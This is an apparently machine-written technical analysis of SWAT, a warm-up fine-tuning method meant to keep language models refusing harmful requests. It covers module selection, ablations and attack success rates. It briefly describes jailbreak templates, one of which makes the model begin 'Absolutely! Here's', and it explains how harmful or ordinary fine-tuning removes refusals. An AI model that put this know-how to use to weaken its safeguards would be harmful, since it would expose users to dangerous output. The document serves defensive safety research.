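The next step is to find out which modules affect the classifier. Du and colleagues set half of a weight matrix to zero in four ways: the first half of its rows, the second half of its rows, the first half of its columns, and the second half of its columns. Zeroing rows removes some of the module's outputs, and zeroing columns makes it ignore some of its inputs. Take a module with the matrix

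$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the input (1, 1). Its output is normally (3, 7). The four changes turn this into (0, 7), (3, 0), (2, 4) and (1, 3).

After each change, the researchers run the test instructions through the damaged model and apply the original classifier. The module's sensitivity is the drop in accuracy,

$$\delta=\text{Acc}(\text{original model})-\text{Acc}(\text{damaged model})$$

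where the second term is an average over the four changes. A module with a small $\delta$ counts as robust. If accuracy is normally 99.5% and falls to an average of 70.5%, then $\delta$ is 29 points and the module is very sensitive.

They measured $\delta$ for the Q, K, V and O matrices in single layers, two adjacent layers and four adjacent layers. Modules in deep layers, near the output, were more robust than those in early layers. Q and K were more sensitive in the two Llama models, and O and V were more sensitive in Qwen2. Modules that were robust individually could be sensitive in combination. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing half of O in either layer 0 or layer 1 made little difference, but zeroing half of O in both layers made a much larger difference.

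Du and colleagues suggest that early changes grow as they pass through the later layers. The model's structure makes some difference between early and late layers likely, whatever the classifier measures, because the final hidden state is a sum of contributions from every layer. Damage to the first layer can alter all 32 contributions, while damage to the last layer's attention changes only that layer's contribution.

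A classifier for something unrelated to safety, such as whether an instruction is about cooking, might therefore show the same pattern. Du and colleagues don't include such a comparison, so a large $\delta$ could mean either that a module matters for safety or that the model can barely process text without it.

### The search for a robust set

Modules that are robust individually can be sensitive in combination, so testing each one and keeping those with a small $\delta$ isn't enough. Du and colleagues' search zeroes all the selected modules together. It goes through the module types in the order Q, K, O, V. For each type, it starts with the last four layers and adds four more at a time, moving towards the input.

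At each step, the search applies the four changes and takes the lowest of the four accuracies. If this is at most 0.5 points below the original accuracy, the search adds four more layers. Otherwise, it removes the last four and moves on to the next type. It selects only from the second half of the layers (layers 16 to 31 in a 32-layer model, counting from zero).

The table shows an invented run on such a model. The classifier originally gets 198 of the 200 test instructions right, so the search accepts a score of 197 or more.

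| Type | Layers under test | Already selected | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 28–31 | none | 198 | continue |
| Q | 24–31 | none | 197 | continue |
| Q | 20–31 | none | 195 | keep Q in 24–31 |
| K | 28–31 | Q in 24–31 | 197 | continue |
| K | 24–31 | Q in 24–31 | 196 | keep K in 28–31 |
| O | 28–31 | Q in 24–31, K in 28–31 | 197 | continue |
| O | 24–31 | Q in 24–31, K in 28–31 | 194 | keep O in 28–31 |
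| V | 28–31 | Q in 24–31, K and O in 28–31 | 196 | keep no V modules |

This run selects 16 of the 128 attention modules. The V modules in the last four layers might have passed if the search had started with them, but the Q modules had already used up the tolerance. The result therefore depends on the order in which the search tests the module types. The published algorithm uses only one order, although the most sensitive types differ between Llama and Qwen2.

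Taking the lowest accuracy makes the search stricter than the definition of $\delta$, which uses the average. Suppose the original accuracy is 99% and the four changes give accuracies of 99%, 99%, 99% and 97%. The average is 98.5%, a drop of 0.5 points, so the modules would pass if the search used the average. But the lowest value is two points below the original, so the search rejects them. The stricter test is a sensible precaution, since training might resemble the most damaging change more than the average one.

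The searches selected 36 of the 128 attention modules in Llama 2 (28.15%), 24 of 128 in Llama 3 (18.75%) and 12 of 112 in Qwen2 (10.7%). In Llama 2, the LoRA adapters on the selected modules have about 2.4 million trainable parameters, out of 8.4 million for all the attention modules.

Part of the difference between models may come from how the algorithm zeroes rows. It is written for matrices with as many rows as the hidden state has entries. That is true of Llama 2 7B, but in Llama 3 8B the K and V matrices have only 1,024 rows, because several attention heads share the same keys and values. Zeroing the first 2,048 rows would therefore blank the whole matrix, and zeroing the next 2,048 would do nothing. Qwen2 7B has the same mismatch. If the researchers' code follows the published pseudocode, the search was harder for K and V modules to pass in these two models, which may be one reason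 it selected fewer modules.

### A tolerance of one instruction

The tolerance of 0.5 points corresponds to one test instruction. Du and colleagues reported an accuracy of 99.5% for Llama 2 7B in the 2024 version and 99.0% in the published paper, so repeating the measurement changed the result by as much as the search allows. A different set of test pairs could probably have produced a different set of modules.

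A small drop on 200 instructions could also underestimate the drop in general. If zeroing the modules causes one new error among 200 independent instructions, the true rate of new errors could plausibly be almost 3%.

When Du and colleagues zeroed parts of the finished module sets, the original classifier's accuracy fell by 0.5 points or less in all three models. This isn't independent confirmation, because the search had used the same test instructions to choose the modules.

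They also repeated the check after SWAT training, with a classifier trained on the new hidden states. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point in Llama 2 and by 0.5 points in the other two models. The selected modules were still fairly robust, although the drop in Llama 2 was twice the maximum allowed in the search.

### Whether zeroing predicts the effect of training

Du and colleagues tested the pattern across layers directly by fine-tuning only the first four or only the last four layers of each model and measuring refusals. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent, measured by keyword matching, with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

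| Model | Before fine-tuning | First four layers | Last four layers | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.12 | 34.12 | 13.61 | 61.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.73 | 77.67 | 15.18 | 71.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.91 | 60.21 | 17.58 | 69.09 |

In every model, training the first four layers damaged safety far more than training the last four. In Llama 3, training the first four raised the attack success rate (ASR) even more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Training the last four had a modest effect on the Llama models and none on Qwen2.

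In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, four layers at a time. The attack success rate (ASR) was 59.9% after tuning the first four layers, 37.0% for layers 14 to 17 and 11.6% for the last four. In the 13B model, the corresponding figures were 58.6%, 30.7% and 8.3%. This was the order expected from the zeroing results.

Zeroing also did better here than the scaling test used in SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers. That band excludes the first four layers, and training those layers removed many refusals.

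The four-layer test would be more convincing if task accuracy were reported. If the last four layers learned less from the data than the first four, that could explain some of their smaller effect on safety. The test also compares whole bands of layers, so it doesn't show whether the search picked the right types of module within the deep layers. The comparison with randomly chosen modules, covered in the next section, comes closer to testing the selected set.

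Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 100 harmful examples, with less reassuring results. When they trained only the last four layers, five of their six models lost most of their refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 1% of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard rated 70% to 75% of its answers unsafe. Training only the first four layers was somewhat worse, with 90% to 94% of answers rated unsafe.

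In other models the difference was much larger. Qwen2.5 14B also lost nearly all its standard refusals when only its last four layers were trainable, but at most 2% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 60% to 74% after training the first four. So changes to deep layers generally seem less dangerous, as Du and colleagues found, but harmful training data can still make them dangerous in some models.

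The two groups' results are compatible if zeroing predicts the effects of training on harmless data better than those of training on harmful data. Zeroing makes a large change that is unrelated to the training data. If the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have a typical size of 0.02, zeroing half of them is a change of length 58. In one of Lee and colleagues' attacks, LoRA updates with an average length of only about 0.6 per module removed every refusal from Llama 3.1 8B. Training on harmful examples changes the weights in ways that make compliance more likely, and zeroing half a matrix will rarely resemble such a change.

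### Lost features or a moved threshold

A change to a module may lower the classifier's accuracy without making the model worse at distinguishing harmful instructions, because all the scores may have moved past the fixed cut-off together. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of shift after harmful fine-tuning, though the ranking of prompts stayed mostly the same. The further the average score moved, the worse the old cut-off worked, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

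Accuracy alone can't show which of these happened in SWAT's models. Llama 2's 80.5% accuracy means 39 errors among 200 instructions. If all 39 are harmful instructions with scores just below 0.5, a lower cut-off might correct them. If the errors are spread over both kinds of instruction, the original boundary probably no longer has the right direction. Du and colleagues report neither the split nor the AUROC. Another simple check would be to count how often the harmful version in each of their pairs still scores higher than the harmless version.

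The direction that separates the two kinds of prompt can also change without much harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that this direction turned by up to 35° between a base model and two models built on it, but classifiers from the base model ranked prompts about as well as before. After a 35° turn, the old direction still picks up cos 35° = 0.82 of a difference along the new one. Harmful fine-tuning can turn the direction further. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the average turn was 54.4° without a defence and 20.4° with SAFEHOLD, the paper's own defence.

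Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that drift in a model's hidden states can stop a classifier from ranking toxic comments above non-toxic ones. They trained classifiers on hidden states from two Qwen models, then added artificial drift. With drift of size 0.02, which they equate to a rotation of about 1°, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. That is no better than guessing, and choosing a new cut-off could not fix it.

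If they applied their random drift as their formula states, however, it is much larger than 1°. The formula adds noise of size 0.02 to each of at least 896 entries of a vector of length 1. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns the vector by roughly 31°. The noise also disturbs each prompt independently, whereas fine-tuning may shift similar prompts in similar ways.

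Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every hidden state. This is hard to explain, because such a small shared shift changes all the scores by about the same amount and should leave their ranking almost intact. They also caution that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. Lee and colleagues took their measurements on models that had actually lost their refusals, so their results are better evidence about fine-tuning.

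A shift in the scores might make a module look sensitive when it isn't, and the search would then leave out a usable module. A module that looks robust but can still weaken refusals is more dangerous. This could happen because the classifier learns to tell whether an instruction is harmful, and a model can recognise harm without refusing.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used two linear classifiers to study models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, one to predict whether a request was harmful and the other to predict whether the model would refuse it. After fine-tuning, the first still scored 0.98 in both models, but the second's score collapsed. SWAT's labels are like those of the first classifier, whose score hardly reflected the damage.

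SWAT's results show the same gap. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 answered 41% of plain AdvBench requests, but a new classifier still separated harmful from harmless instructions with 99.5% accuracy.

SWAT's classifier is a better proxy than its labels suggest because it uses the hidden state from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. In an aligned model, that word usually begins a refusal if the instruction is harmful, so the classifier may have learned to detect the coming refusal, even though its labels describe only the instruction. If so, the instructions that the original classifier gets wrong after fine-tuning should mostly be harmful ones that the model now answers. Du and colleagues could check this by comparing the misclassified instructions with the harmful ones that the fine-tuned model answers.

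### Robust attention modules and damage in late MLPs

SWAT treats some of the deepest attention modules as the safest to change, while Guo and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to MLP matrices near the output. Both findings can be correct because they concern different modules. SWAT's LoRA runs freeze the MLPs, but Guo and colleagues saw the most damage after full fine-tuning, which changes both the attention modules and the MLPs.

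Attention and MLPs also seem to play different roles in refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) copied the outputs of selected attention layers from a harmful prompt to a matching harmless one, and vice versa, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to refuse. Across three models, then restoring the original outputs of later MLPs removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the effect. Restoring later attention outputs reduced the effect less consistently and in one case increased it by 34.6%.

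This suggests that attention often influences refusals through the MLPs that follow it. An attention module in an early layer can act through many MLPs, while one in the last layer can act only through that layer's MLP. That could explain why training deep attention modules does less damage.

However, the zeroing test might not reveal the importance of late MLPs either. The 2024 version also tested the gate, up and down matrices, but Du and colleagues found Q and K more sensitive than all the other types, so the test didn't single out the down matrices. A customer who extended SWAT's search to the MLPs could end up training the matrices where Guo and colleagues found the most change, though that change may not be what removes refusals.

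The late attention modules and the late MLPs also work on the same hidden state, since each layer's attention adds its output to that state just before the MLP processes it. Training the attention could therefore weaken refusals even if the MLP's weights don't change. Fine-tuning the late attention and late MLP matrices separately, on the same data and to the same task accuracy, would show which is safer to train.

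## Training the robust modules first

The search described above selects late attention modules that seem safe to change. SWAT first trains only these modules for some epochs, then trains all the attention modules together. The first version of the method, from October 2024, trained every module from the start but at very different speeds.

### Two learning rates

In that version, which they called ML-LR, Du and colleagues gave the robust modules a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the other modules 2 × 10⁻⁸. Given the same gradient, a module at the lower rate needs 10,000 updates to move as far as a robust module moves in one. Training made three passes over 30,000 general instructions. Even with one example per update, the other modules could move only about as far as nine updates at the higher rate would take them, so ML-LR practically froze them.

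The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven tests, in percent. GPT-3 wrote the training data for one set of runs and GPT-4 for the other. An attack counted as a success if a GPT-4 judge scored the answer above 1 for harmfulness, so these figures are not comparable with SWAT's later ones, which use keyword matching.

| Model | Before | GPT-3 data, ordinary | GPT-3 data, ML-LR | GPT-4 data, ordinary | GPT-4 data, ML-LR |
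|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.4 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 29.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 71.9 | 23.1 | 45.3 | 11.1 |

ML-LR prevented at least 70% of the rise in every case. The models might simply have learned less from the data, so Du and colleagues compared three epochs of ML-LR with one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, which fitted the training data slightly less well. For Llama 2 7B, ML-LR gave a training loss of 1.072 and an ASR of 14.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning gave a loss of 1.087 and an ASR of 37.3%. The other two models showed similar gaps, so ML-LR weakened safety less for about the same fit to the data.

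However, the models had little to learn from these instructions. On a five-point scale, the quality of Llama 2 7B's answers fell from 4.06 to 3.67 after ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-4 data, and to 3.66 after ML-LR. On a task like this, ML-LR can nearly freeze most modules without losing any improvement that ordinary fine-tuning would bring.

To give the model something new to learn, the researchers invented two arithmetic operators, a & b = a + b + 1 and a @ b = a × b + 1, so (6 @ 6) & 8 is 46. They set the learning rates to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the robust modules and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the others. They lowered the ratio between the rates from 10,000 to 25 so that the other modules could learn too.

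ML-LR generally needed two or three more epochs than ordinary fine-tuning to learn the task about as well. Llama 2 7B solved 15% of the test problems before training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 88% after six epochs, with an ASR of 31.6%, while ML-LR raised it to 87% after eight epochs, with an ASR of 15.0%. Llama 3.1 8B solved every problem after either kind of training, but ML-LR took six epochs instead of three. Its ASR was 9.7% with ML-LR and 21.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

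### From two speeds to two phases

Training only the robust modules would be the simplest defence if they are safe to train, but Llama 2 failed to improve on the reasoning task when trained this way. In the published paper, Du and colleagues suggest that so few modules have too little capacity to learn the task. Their position could also be the reason, because late attention modules can't change how earlier layers process a problem. Giving the same modules higher-rank LoRA adapters would help separate these explanations. The test was also shorter than ordinary fine-tuning, apparently four epochs instead of ten for Llama 2, so it doesn't quite show what the robust modules could learn with equal training.

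SWAT therefore uses this training only as a first phase:

1. Find the robust modules with the classifier-guided search.
2. In the warm-up phase, keep all other modules fixed and train the robust ones for a chosen number of epochs, on the customer's instructions and answers together.
3. In the standard phase, start from the resulting weights and train all the Q, K, V and O modules, including the robust ones, for ten epochs on the answers alone.

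Neither phase adds safety examples or rewards refusals. Any protection has to come from which modules learn first and what they learn.

The standard phase uses the usual fine-tuning loss, which counts only the answer's tokens. The warm-up loss also counts the instruction's tokens. For an instruction with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, it is

$$L_{\text{both}}=-\sum_{s=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(x_s\mid x_{<s})-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})$$

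The first sum trains the model to predict the customer's instructions, and the second is the usual loss on the answers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three instruction tokens and 0.9 to each of two answer tokens. The answer-only loss is 0.21 and the combined loss is 2.29, so most of the change to the model comes from training on the instruction.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed this combined loss in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* to reduce overfitting, and Du and colleagues adopted it because a small set of modules might overfit. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on about 1,000 examples, the combined loss gave a slightly worse fit to the training answers (a loss of 1.45 instead of 1.37) but a better fit to answers in another data set (1.17 instead of 1.32). It helped most when the data set was small or when long instructions came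 with short answers. SWAT's data set has more than 16,000 examples, many with long worked answers, so it isn't an obvious case for this loss.

There was also little reason to expect the combined loss to protect refusals. Shi and colleagues started from base models and did not measure refusals. Their closest measure, an average over tests of truthfulness, toxicity and ethics, rose on four of seven data sets and fell on three. They also warn that training on toxic instructions could make a model's output worse. On contaminated data, SWAT's warm-up would do such training, because it would teach the model to write harmful requests as well as answer them.

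SWAT's warm-up counts the instruction tokens fully in the loss, and its standard phase ignores them. Du and colleagues tried only these two extremes, but intermediate weights are also possible. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on instructions and answers.

### Why a head start might protect the other modules

Du and colleagues argue that the warm-up lowers the loss before the other modules start learning, so those modules need to change less. An earlier method for image classifiers works similarly. To adapt a pretrained image model to a new task, developers usually replace its last layer, the head, with a new one that starts from random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares training the whole model at once with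 training the head first and then the whole model.

They explain the benefit with a simple model whose output is $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and $v$ is the head. For one example with target $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$-2\,(y-v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top$$

The first factor is the remaining error. If the head already gives the right answer, the gradient is zero and the features don't change.

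Suppose the model has one feature with the value 1, its output is the feature multiplied by the head, and the target is 2. If the head starts at 0.5, the output is 0.5, and training both numbers in small steps until the output is right moves the feature from 1 to 1.55. If the head has already reached 1.5 before both are trained together, the feature moves only to 1.21, and if the head has reached 2, the feature doesn't move.

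However, a lower loss does not always mean a smaller first step. The gradient on the feature has a size of 1.5 in both of the first two cases, because the smaller error in the second case is multiplied by a larger head. The feature still moves less overall in the second case, because training has less error left to remove.

The experiments confirmed that the features change much less when the head is trained first. On a set of animal photographs, they moved by an average distance of 0.0011, compared with 0.0188 under ordinary fine-tuning. Across ten tests on images unlike the training data, average accuracy was 68.9% with the head trained first and 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Safety is similar because a customer's training data rarely include harmful requests, so refusals also depend on how the model behaves outside that data.

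The comparison has limits because Kumar and colleagues' large initial error came from the randomly initialised head, whereas SWAT starts with a complete model that can already do part of the task. Their first phase also taught the model most of the task, since training only the head gave 82.9% accuracy on images like the training data, close to the 85.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. SWAT's warm-up did not improve task accuracy in this way, so the other modules may still have most of the task to learn.

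### Whether the robust modules take over the learning

The next table shows the effect of the warm-up alone, before the standard phase.

| Model | Training loss | Task accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.72 → 0.83 | 41.6 → 41.2 | 6.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.37 → 0.72 | 73.6 → 62.8 | 5.7 → 16.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.38 → 0.88 | 63.4 → 64.4 | 19.1 → 24.2 |

The loss roughly halved for the two Llama models and fell by just over a third for Qwen2. Du and colleagues conclude that the robust modules learn "low-level features" during the warm-up, leaving the other modules to learn the high-level features that matter for the task. They don't define or measure either kind of feature. Their evidence is that the loss fell while task accuracy was "essentially unchanged".

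This is true of Llama 2 and Qwen2, but Llama 3 lost 10.8 percentage points, or 54 of the 500 test questions, which is too large a drop to be chance. Its training loss fell, but it became worse at solving the problems. It may have memorised examples, or learned the style of the answers at the expense of its own reasoning. The loss on new examples would show whether it was memorising.

Du and colleagues also don't say which tokens the reported loss covers, so it is unclear how much of the fall in loss comes from predicting the answers better. If the loss includes the instructions, some of the fall comes from predicting the customer's questions better, which the standard phase doesn't train the model to do.

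The standard phase still has to provide almost all the improvement on the task, and it weakens safety further. Llama 2's attack success rate rises by about 6 points in the warm-up and another 16 in the standard phase, while Qwen2's rises by about 5 and then another 32. Nothing in the standard phase directly limits this damage, so SWAT depends on the warm-up having a lasting effect.

Du and colleagues looked for this effect in the weights. For each module, they measured the distance between its original and final weights after SWAT and subtracted the same distance after ordinary fine-tuning. A positive difference means that the module's weights moved further with SWAT.

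| Model | Robust modules, average difference | Other modules, average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.06 | −2.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | +14.56 | −3.46 |
| Qwen2 7B | +14.97 | −2.78 |

In all three models, the other modules moved less with a warm-up than without one. Both cases used the same learning rate and ten epochs, so the difference is good evidence that a warm-up shrinks later updates. Du and colleagues report only the differences in distance, not the distances themselves, so it is unclear how much the updates shrink.

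The claim that learning shifts to the robust modules fits Llama 3 best. If the averages count every module equally, its 24 robust modules moved about 350 units further in total, and its 104 other modules moved about 360 units less. In Llama 2, the 36 robust modules moved only about 2 units further in total, while the other 92 moved about 270 less. Distance is a crude measure of learning, but by this measure, learning in Llama 2 did not shift to the robust modules. They may instead have changed in a different direction, which distance doesn't measure.

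Smaller updates also don't explain why some models kept more safety than others. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SWAT reduced the changes to the other modules by similar amounts in the three models, but it lowered ASR by 40 points for Llama 3, 33 for Llama 2 and only 13 for Qwen2. Lu and colleagues had already found that a model can stop refusing harmful requests even when its weights stay close to those of the aligned model.

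### Which parts of the method matter

Du and colleagues also changed parts of SWAT separately and measured the final ASR. The table compares these runs with ordinary fine-tuning, in percent.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 epochs | 61.18 | 71.30 | 69.09 |
| Ordinary, as many epochs as SWAT | 61.76 | 72.64 | 70.55 |
| SWAT with random modules | 60.61 | 68.61 | 63.06 |
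| SWAT with the answer-only loss throughout | 36.18 | 50.33 | 56.18 |
| SWAT | 27.82 | 31.37 | 55.87 |

SWAT trains for longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but the extra training does not explain its safety gains. The second row shows that extra epochs of ordinary fine-tuning slightly raised ASR in all three models. This comparison matters because some models in the Canadian study regained their refusals when training continued.

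For the most important comparison, Du and colleagues replaced the robust modules in the warm-up with an equal number chosen at random. ASR for Llama 2 was then almost as high as after ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama 3 kept less than 3 points of its 40-point improvement. The warm-up therefore does very little for these two models unless it trains the robust modules. Qwen2 kept 6 points of its 13-point improvement, so almost half of it didn't depend on the search for robust modules.

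Even so, this doesn't show that the classifier chose well among the late modules. The search covers only the second half of the layers, but Du and colleagues don't mention restricting the random sets in the same way. If they drew those sets from all layers, about half of the modules would be early ones, which their four-layer test had shown to be more dangerous to train. A simple rule, such as warming up the attention modules in the last few layers, might then work as well as the search. Random sets drawn only from the late layers would test this. Qwen2 would be the most informative model to test, because its robust set contains only 12 of the 56 modules in the second half.

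Two jailbreaks, SAP30 and CompObj, also account for two thirds of the 33-point gap in Llama 2's average ASR between the robust and random modules. SAP30 casts the model as a ruthless business owner, and CompObj tells it to start with "Absolutely! Here's". Each applies one fixed template to all 110 harmful requests. With random modules, both attacks succeeded about 85% of the time. With the robust modules, SAP30 succeeded 23% of the time and CompObj 15%.

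On plain requests from AdvBench, the difference was much smaller for Llama 2 (22% with the robust modules and 33% with random ones). Llama 3 did slightly worse with the robust modules, at 37% compared with 32%. The 110 results for each jailbreak are weaker evidence than 110 different attacks would be, because a model may respond similarly to prompts that share a template. Testing more random sets of modules and more training seeds would show how stable the gap is.

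The combined loss had very different effects on the three models. Replacing it with the answer-only loss in the warm-up raised ASR by 19 points for Llama 3, 8 points for Llama 2 and a negligible 0.3 points for Qwen2. The increase for Llama 3 was nearly half as large as SWAT's total improvement for that model. Task accuracy changed by only 0.2 points in each model.

Du and colleagues introduced the combined loss to prevent overfitting, but these results don't show that it protects safety that way. Task accuracy barely changed, which gives no sign that the loss reduced overfitting on the task. The loss may instead help because it trains the robust modules partly on the instructions during the warm-up, so that training does less to change how the model starts its answers. Tracking the probability of a refusal at the first answer token, with and without the instruction term, would test this.

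The combined loss doesn't seem to be enough on its own either. The description implies that the runs that trained random modules first also used it. If so, it gave Llama 2 almost no protection in those runs.

### How long to warm up

Du and colleagues tried warm-ups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. For Llama 2, two or four epochs greatly reduced ASR and kept task accuracy high, while longer warm-ups could lower accuracy. Llama 3 and Qwen2 needed more than eight epochs to do well on both measures. Du and colleagues appear to have settled on four epochs for Llama 2 and 16 for the other two, judging from the total number of epochs in their comparison with longer ordinary training.

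They suggest that a model with a larger share of robust modules needs a shorter warm-up. Llama 2 fits this pattern, with the largest share (28%) and the shortest warm-up, but three models are too few to establish a rule. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) also reports that the length of the first phase matters when the head is trained first.

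A customer would have to find a suitable warm-up length by trial. Each trial needs a complete run, because the model's safety and task accuracy after the warm-up don't show how it will perform at the end. The customer should also use different harmful prompts to choose the length than to run the final test. Du and colleagues don't mention using a separate set, so their results may be somewhat better than a new customer would get.

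SWAT took between 1.28 and 2.07 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. If the lower figure is for Llama 2, which had four warm-up epochs in addition to ten normal ones, and the higher figure is for a model with 16 warm-up epochs, each warm-up epoch took about 70% as long as a normal epoch. Training so few modules doesn't save more time because every example still passes through the whole model. The saving probably comes from the backward pass, which can stop at the earliest robust module. The search for robust modules should add little time, since it only runs a few hundred short instructions through damaged copies of the model, but trying several warm-up lengths would multiply the training time.

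## How well warm-up training works

SWAT lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning in every model that Du and colleagues tested, and the models learned their tasks about as well as with ordinary training. On harmless data, SWAT prevented about 61% of the rise in ASR for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but only 26% for Qwen2 7B. When the data for Llama 2 included 100 harmful examples, SWAT prevented 22% of the rise.

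### The tests

The main experiments use the mixture of reasoning problems and Alpaca dialogues described earlier. The reasoning problems come from UltraInteract, and Du and colleagues measured task accuracy on 500 test questions from the same collection. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on all the Q, K, V and O matrices for ten epochs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In the SWAT runs, the same ten epochs followed the warm-up.

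The safety test has six sets of prompts:

- AdvBench and CatQA each supply 110 plain harmful requests. Du and colleagues left out the requests they had used in the search for robust modules.
- SAP30 and CompObj each wrap 110 requests in one fixed jailbreak template.
- AutoDAN and PAIR each cover 50 requests, and a program generates a separate jailbreak for every request.

Keyword matching determines whether an attack counts as successful. GPT-4o also rates each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average attack success rate (ASR) gives the six sets equal weight, so each PAIR prompt affects the average more than twice as much as each AdvBench prompt.

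### SWAT against ordinary fine-tuning

The table shows average ASR and task accuracy, in percent. Each cell gives the values before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after SWAT. All runs use the reasoning data except those in the row for GSM8K, the school maths problems.

| Model and training | ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.12 / 61.18 / 27.82 | 41.6 / 66.0 / 66.8 |
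| Llama 3 8B | 5.73 / 71.30 / 31.37 | 73.6 / 76.6 / 76.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.91 / 69.09 / 55.87 | 63.4 / 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 6.12 / 51.40 / 29.18 | 21.8 / 32.2 / 31.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.79 / 60.55 / 31.82 | 52.0 / 70.2 / 70.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights trained | 6.12 / 72.58 / 34.88 | 41.6 / 68.8 / 68.6 |

SWAT changed task accuracy by at most 0.8 points, or about four questions in 500. The benefit also carried over to a larger model and to full fine-tuning. The paper's text gives the gain under full fine-tuning as 43.85 points, but the scores in its table differ by 37.70. Longer training does not explain the gains, since the ordinary runs of equal length described earlier were no safer than the ten-epoch runs, and their accuracy was within a point.

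Every model was still much less safe than before fine-tuning. Even in the best case, Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the reasoning data, the attack success rate was more than four times its original level.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. The next table gives ASR after ordinary fine-tuning and then after SWAT.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 30.9 → 21.8 | 40.9 → 37.3 | 38.2 → 21.8 |
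| CatQA | 36.4 → 20.9 | 50.0 → 32.7 | 59.1 → 32.7 |
| SAP30 | 81.8 → 22.7 | 96.4 → 3.6 | 89.1 → 90.9 |
| CompObj | 80.0 → 15.5 | 84.6 → 34.6 | 88.2 → 70.9 |
| AutoDAN | 70.0 → 24.0 | 80.0 → 34.0 | 62.0 → 48.0 |
| PAIR | 68.0 → 62.0 | 76.0 → 46.0 | 78.0 → 70.8 |

SAP30 and CompObj, the two fixed templates, account for around 60% of the improvement in the average for the two Llama models. On Qwen2, SWAT gave no protection against SAP30, which had succeeded only 23.6% of the time before fine-tuning. After SWAT, PAIR still worked on Llama 2 almost as often as after ordinary training.

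On plain requests, keyword matching probably understates what SWAT achieved, because many of the answers it counts as successful attacks on the SWAT models were fairly mild. By keywords, SWAT prevented only four of Llama 3's 45 failures on the 110 AdvBench requests, but GPT-4o's average score for the same set fell from 2.64 to 1.73. Even if every answer with a refusal phrase scored 1, the 41 answers without one would average only about 3. The same calculation gives about 5 for the 45 failures after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 2, the averages are 1.8 with SWAT and 4.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

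GPT-4o's scores also make SWAT look better on average. Llama 2's average score was 1.20 before fine-tuning, 3.33 after ordinary training and 1.68 with SWAT, so SWAT prevented 77% of the rise. It prevented 73% for Llama 3 and 25% for Qwen2, so the weak result on Qwen2 does not depend on the scoring method.

### Other defences on Llama 2

Du and colleagues ran the competing defences only on Llama 2. The table shows their results on the reasoning data, first without and then with the 100 harmful examples. The SPPFT figures for contaminated data come from the group's paper on the refusal direction.

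| Method | ASR, harmless data (%) | Harm score | Accuracy (%) | ASR, contaminated data (%) | Harm score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.18 | 3.33 | 66.0 | 67.06 | 3.76 | 66.6 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 35.27 | 2.51 | 66.8 | 46.43 | 3.10 | 65.0 |
| Lisa | 87.58 | 4.38 | 62.6 | – | – | – |
| SPPFT | 47.42 | 2.78 | 59.6 | 76.21 | 3.88 | 55.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 42.64 | 2.88 | 57.2 | 38.70 | 2.75 | 64.4 |
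| RESTA | 49.00 | 2.87 | 64.2 | 50.07 | 3.11 | 64.4 |
| RESTA with DARE | 48.61 | 2.95 | 65.8 | 50.88 | 3.15 | 64.4 |
| SWAT | 27.82 | 1.68 | 66.8 | 53.36 | 2.95 | 66.2 |

On harmless data, SWAT had the lowest ASR and harm score, and it tied for the highest accuracy. The closest alternative, adding 1,000 safety examples to the data, had the same accuracy but an ASR 7.45 points higher.

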